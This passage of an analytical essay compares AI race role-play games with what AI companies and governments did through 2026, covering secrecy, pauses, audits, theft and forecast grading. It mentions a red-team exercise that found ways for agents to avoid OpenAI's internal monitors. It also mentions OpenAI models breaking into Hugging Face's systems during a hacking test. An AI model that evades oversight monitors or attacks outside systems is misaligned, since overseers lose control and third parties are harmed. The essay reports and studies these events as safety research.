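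Players also have much less time than real decision-makers. When Green had people act out the nurses' dispute, most groups took less than an hour. Two groups of experienced managers, union negotiators and mediators were still arguing after an hour and a half, when he stopped them. Both then correctly predicted the settlement, so the time limit did no harm in this case. It probably does more harm in Intelligence Rising, where an afternoon can cover eight years. A team with ten minutes left has to choose something even if it dislikes all its options, whereas a real government could commission a study, wait for an election or leave the problem unresolved.

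Players may also want something to happen. Organisers are unlikely to plan an uneventful session for a dozen busy people, and a player who does nothing may feel she has wasted her time. But Green's students role-played a dispute with two armies on a border and a threat to bomb a dam, and nine groups out of ten settled peacefully. Players don't always choose the most exciting ending, at least when their task is to resolve a dispute and the session will finish on time whatever they decide.

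### How AI race exercises compare

Armstrong recommends role-play for conflicts in which two parties interact, the changes are large and there are few similar events to learn from. He expects it to lose its advantage when many parties are involved. Starting in 1908, students at Washington and Lee University in Virginia held mock conventions to predict whom the party out of power would nominate for president. From 1936, when polls began, to 1984, the students were right 8 times out of 12, as often as the polls.

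An AI race involves conflict, large changes and few precedents, as Armstrong's conditions require. It differs from the conflicts in Green's tests in most other ways:

| Feature of Green's tests | Intelligence Rising | AI Futures Project exercise | RAND's Day After AGI exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or a few known parties deal with each other | Partly; there are four teams, but the real companies may change | Partly; there are about a dozen players, and one plays an AI that doesn't exist yet | No; nobody plays the rival |
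| The dispute already exists and is well defined | No; players create their own disputes over several years | No; the story starts in an imagined future | Partly; the crisis is specific but imaginary |
| Players choose from a few outcomes | No | No | Partly; players receive prepared options but can change them |
| The players alone settle the outcome | No; dice and the facilitator decide a lot | No; the facilitator decides how the world responds | Partly; they settle their advice, but the organisers decide what happens next |
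| Several groups face the same situation | Partly; there were 43 games, but the rules and the technology changed | Partly; the organisers have tried different variants | Yes, with small changes between sessions |

Of the exercises in the table, RAND's are the most like Green's tests, but nobody in them plays China. Having someone answer for the other side seems to have made role-play accurate. RAND's players instead discuss what China might do, much like the participants in *Role Thinking*, who did little better than guessing. This matters less for RAND than for a forecaster, because RAND aims to prepare officials.

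The negotiations in Intelligence Rising resemble the successful tests more than any other part of the game. When two governments discuss a treaty face to face, the players decide what to offer and whether to accept. Green's results give some reason to take such a decision seriously, especially if several groups make the same one. They don't support trusting the dice roll that decides whether an AI is safe, or a chain of 20 decisions in which each depends on the last. If players had a 90% chance of getting each decision right, independent of the others, they would get all 20 right only about 12% of the time.

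### Possible, likely or 60%

A single session can show that a behaviour is possible if people who know the subject find each step believable. One attack by Van Riper was enough to give the US Navy a problem to consider. A game in which thieves steal a company's finished AI on the last day is likewise a good reason to check how real companies protect theirs.

Calling the theft likely would take more evidence. Different groups should reach the same result under conditions like those in Green's tests, and should still reach it when the situation is described differently. Armstrong suggests about ten sessions, half with one description and half with another, and more if the answers differ greatly. He would also ask some players to act as they themselves would and others to act as they think the real person would. Many players of Intelligence Rising found it hard to imagine themselves as Chinese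 officials, so the two instructions might well lead players to portray China differently.

Probabilities estimated from role-play are even harder to justify. Armstrong would take four strikes in five sessions to mean an 80% chance of a strike, but the tests mainly measured whether role-play picked the right outcome, and eight conflicts are too few to check such percentages. Running only a few sessions adds more uncertainty. If the side that was behind attacked in six games out of ten, the true rate for games of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. That range doesn't account for any differences between how the players and real governments behave.

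Organisers of AI race exercises could build a track record by forecasting smaller disputes first. They could choose a real dispute between an AI company and a government, with a fixed deadline for settling it. Before the deadline, they would list the possible outcomes, run ten role-play sessions and publish a forecast based on the results. After 20 or 30 disputes, they would know how often their games had predicted the outcome.

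## The games compared with what AI companies and governments have done

Nobody appears to have built such a track record for AI race games, but a rougher check is possible. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have faced some of the same choices as players, and part of what they did is public.

The games most closely match the behavior of AI companies and governments on secrecy. They match it least on restraint, because in August 2026 OpenAI interrupted some of its most advanced training for safety reasons without waiting for its rivals to do the same. There is less evidence on theft, treaties and state control.

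### Secrecy

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

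METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. Teams that hide their research in Intelligence Rising usually do so for the same reason.

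Companies also keep whole models to themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress hadn't sped up. Anthropic's internal models make the acceleration much clearer. A rival that judged Anthropic by its products would therefore underestimate it.

A smaller example is a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version added that exceeding a factor of 2 seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

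However, a secretive team in a game doesn't invite an inspector in, let alone one who may tell everybody that the team is speeding up. METR was free to reveal that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. OpenAI also volunteered bad news in September 2026, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour by its own models.

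In these cases the companies were more secretive about how to build better AI than about what had gone wrong with it. The rules of Intelligence Rising let a team hide or reveal a research project, but don't separate these two kinds of information. The distinction matters because information about danger and information about progress have different effects in several of the mathematical models.

Anthropic's motive is also unclear, because a company would hide anything that might help its rivals whether it wanted to win or to slow the whole race down.

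### Safety work

OpenAI uses automated monitors to watch the AI agents that work inside the company. For three weeks in July and August 2026, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, looked for ways around these monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code, interviewed about a dozen of its researchers and engineers, and found several ways an agent could avoid the monitors. It also reports that when the exercise began, OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

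This looks like the pattern in Intelligence Rising, where companies neglect safety research until late. OpenAI had built agents capable enough to need watching before it could watch all of them reliably. It made large changes soon afterwards. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published at the end of October, describes several layers of automated checks followed by a human response. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run of its most capable models. It also told Reuters that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards (*AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, 2026), though METR hadn't checked the fixes.

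The gaps are not evidence that competition caused them. Skilled people who spend three weeks attacking a complicated system usually find vulnerabilities, and METR also found new ones in Anthropic's monitoring in March. OpenAI's conduct would match the games only if the company knew its monitoring was inadequate and, because a rival was close, spent money on speed instead of fixing it. Establishing that would require OpenAI's internal budgets and emails.

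The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, explicitly allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Players in the paid experiment behaved similarly when they answered a rival's Unsafe move with their own. But OpenAI set conditions that no player faced. It has to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the decision publicly, judge that relaxing the rules won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its requirements secretly, although the company itself decides whether it has met them.

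Anthropic's safety arguments have had problems too. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable about the August edition. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might have crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. A company in a hurry might well miss its own warning sign, but so might a careful one, because the threshold depends on a quantity that METR could only place between 1.3 and 3.

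### A developer that paused

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their hacking ability. On 7 August, the company announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

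Eleven days later, OpenAI gave more details in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research environments. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources into safety.

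This doesn't strictly contradict the finding that no team in Intelligence Rising held back a finished system because of imminent safety concerns. That finding is about radically transformative AI, which would probably win the game, and Astra was not that advanced. Players also sometimes paused at earlier stages, but usually as part of an agreement, whereas OpenAI acted alone. METR's staff arrived at Anthropic the same month and found that the company was speeding up.

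In the simplest race dilemma, a developer would never slow down alone. One explanation for why OpenAI did is that it faced different payoffs. Its models had attacked another company, and the next incident could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. When an accident mainly hurts the company that causes it, even a selfish company may slow down without its rivals doing the same.

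A sceptic could also argue that the company gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, and the company kept working on other things. A company that announces its model may be too dangerous also tells investors how powerful the model is. The delay to Astra was short, since OpenAI was already describing its safeguards for external use of the model by the end of October.

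Still, OpenAI paused the training while it fixed its security, so it was less single-minded than many of the teams in Intelligence Rising. In September it went further with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case, a rigorous argument of the kind used in aviation, a goal it cannot yet meet.

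### Letting inspectors in

Players of Intelligence Rising rarely prioritized auditing AI companies. Real companies have been more open to audits. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR reported that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions.

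In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues complained that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each written a separate safety framework and made little visible progress towards a common one. Two years later, all three were at least letting the same outsider examine their models.

But these inspections are much less strict than a treaty would need. The companies chose to take part, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's later assessment. An inspector looking for a secret project can't let the party being inspected decide what goes in the report. The visits still show that outsiders can study a leading developer's most sensitive work for weeks, which many players might have thought unrealistic.

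### Calls to slow down

According to Brinsa, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warned in September 2026 that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of developing their successors, and he urged all developers to slow down. Two months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before.

Company teams in Intelligence Rising also lobbied for safety while they raced, and the facilitators called it hypocritical. But Amodei, like those players, could be sincere, since lobbying for safety while racing is consistent with either sincerity or hypocrisy. A better test would be whether Anthropic accepted a binding limit when its rivals offered to accept one too.

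Governments have agreed on less. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This fits the games' picture of cooperation as rare, but neither country had to give up anything it wanted or let anyone verify its compliance. We also can't use this agreement to test the finding that somebody usually cheats. That would require a treaty that restricts AI development and that a country might gain from breaking.

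In the games, players often dropped the previous president's AI strategy when a Republican replaced a Democrat. President Trump did something similar in January 2025, when he revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day in office. The last of the 43 games took place in July 2024, so nobody could have fitted them to the event. But anyone who followed American politics could have predicted the repeal without a game, because the Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform and new presidents often cancel their predecessors' orders.

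### Theft and state control

In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. Players of Intelligence Rising also used insiders to access rivals' research. But the files in this case described chips and software, whereas a thief could run a finished model the same day.

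Evaluators have also become targets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A country that wanted to know about several companies' unreleased models might find it easier to attack the organisation that inspects all of them. This move doesn't appear in the published accounts of the games.

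The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit into Intelligence Rising, because no company or government ordered it and nobody plays the AI in that game. It fits the AI Futures Project's exercise better, since a player can have the AI attack someone during the race. It is closer still to RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, in which uncontrolled AI agents carry out a cyberattack. RAND's researchers wrote that attack into the scenario to see how officials would respond, and didn't forecast it.

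If no theft of a leading model were publicly known, that would be weak evidence against the games. Victims may not notice that someone has copied a file, or may not want to tell anyone. The games also place the most damaging thefts in the final turn, which the real race may not have reached.

State involvement so far looks like the middle of a typical game, when governments support companies with money and contracts but have not yet tried to take control of them. In July 2025, for example, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. However, armies have bought technology from private companies for centuries, and most of those companies were never nationalised.

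### The technology tree from 2020

Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that the technology tree they designed for Intelligence Rising in 2020 was a surprisingly reasonable model of AI progress up to 2024. They hadn't specifically anticipated ChatGPT, but they had included a surge in the popularity of AI products.

This was the designers' own verdict, and they didn't publish a score. The tree would be hard to grade properly because dice decide when research succeeds, so the same tree can produce many histories. An outsider could still list each technology with the year when an average game would reach it, then count how many arrived within two years of that date.

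The designers acknowledge that they built the game around large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while start-ups went on to develop some of the most innovative AI. In the game, a start-up appears only as a sudden shock and then plays no further part. They included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. They also say they missed the growing role of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and companies that release models for anyone to download.

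By 2019 the game's designers had seen talented researchers gather at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, so they wrote rules in which talent attracts more talent. But researchers can also leave to start a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Because the game has four fixed teams, it can show a company losing staff to a rival, but not a disagreement about safety creating a new rival. Several of the mathematical models suggest that an extra competitor makes a race more dangerous, so the game may have left out an important way that real races get worse.

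### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* has been better checked against real events because it gave numbers and dates for many of its predictions. In February 2026, two of its authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, graded its predictions for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that real progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, rose surprisingly slowly. The scenario had predicted 85% by mid-2025.

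*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts progress at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when the predictions are grouped by category, and at an average of 75% and a median of 84% when each is treated separately. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, so it is reassuring that they preferred the lower figures.

In the story, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the story's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

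METR's November assessment makes that grading look out of date. Mowshowitz argues that progress is now several months ahead of the story and reports many people have shortened their forecasts. Both assessments can be right, because one covers 2025 and the other mostly covers later events.

METR's estimate is hard to compare directly with *AI 2027* because METR estimated how fast models are improving overall, while the story gives the speed of the search for better methods. In the story, AI makes that search 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. The table converts one measure into the other by assuming that better methods normally account for half of all improvement (an invented share) and using METR's rough guess that AI causes 80% of the acceleration.

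| Overall improvement compared with the earlier rate | Implied speed of the search for better methods | Position in the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | Early 2026 |
| 2 times | 2.6 times | Between early 2026 and January 2027 |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | Past January 2027 |

On these assumptions, METR's central estimate puts Anthropic roughly on schedule. If better methods accounted for only a third of improvement, the middle figure would be 3.4, which would put Anthropic ahead of schedule, as Mowshowitz thinks it is. The evidence therefore supports the story's pace much better than it did in February, but it doesn't yet show whether the story is a few months early or a few months late.

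None of this tests the story's predictions about how people behave, which are mainly what it takes from role-play. For example, in the story China doesn't steal an American company's best model until February 2027. A forecaster could correctly predict how fast AI advances and still misjudge every decision people make in response.

### How much a match is worth

The designers of these games were watching the real race when they wrote the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that AI research became much more secretive during the years they ran Intelligence Rising. Their players also read the news. If a player hides her research because OpenAI hides its research, OpenAI's secrecy can't confirm that the game is accurate.

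A match is also weak evidence if it would have happened anyway. Suppose someone thinks the games are equally likely to be a good guide to company behaviour or useless. She estimates a 95% chance that companies would hide their methods if the games were a good guide, and a 90% chance if they were useless, since most companies keep trade secrets. (These figures and the next ones are invented.) Seeing secrecy should raise her confidence in the games only from 50% to 51%.

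A surprising event can change a reader's confidence in the games much more. She might start out 50% confident that they are a good guide. If she thought a developer had a 20% chance of pausing alone if the games were a good guide and a 50% chance if they were useless, OpenAI's pause should lower her confidence to 29%. A reader who thinks the pause was mostly public relations would choose probabilities closer together and change her mind less.

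The strongest evidence against the games would be people behaving differently from the players in a real situation that resembles the game. For example, a company might believe it had finished a system that would put it permanently ahead, know that a rival was months behind, and still wait because it wasn't sure the system was safe. Or a government might learn that its rival was about to deploy such a system and neither attack nor steal it. Two countries keeping a strict treaty for several years would also count against the games, though less so if inspections were much better than those the players set up.

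Many of the attacks in the games come when somebody is about to win, so peace over Taiwan in 2026 isn't this kind of mismatch. OpenAI's suspended training run could become one. If the company had kept the run on hold while a competitor overtook it, it would have lost far more than two weeks of training, and public relations would be a much less convincing explanation for the pause.
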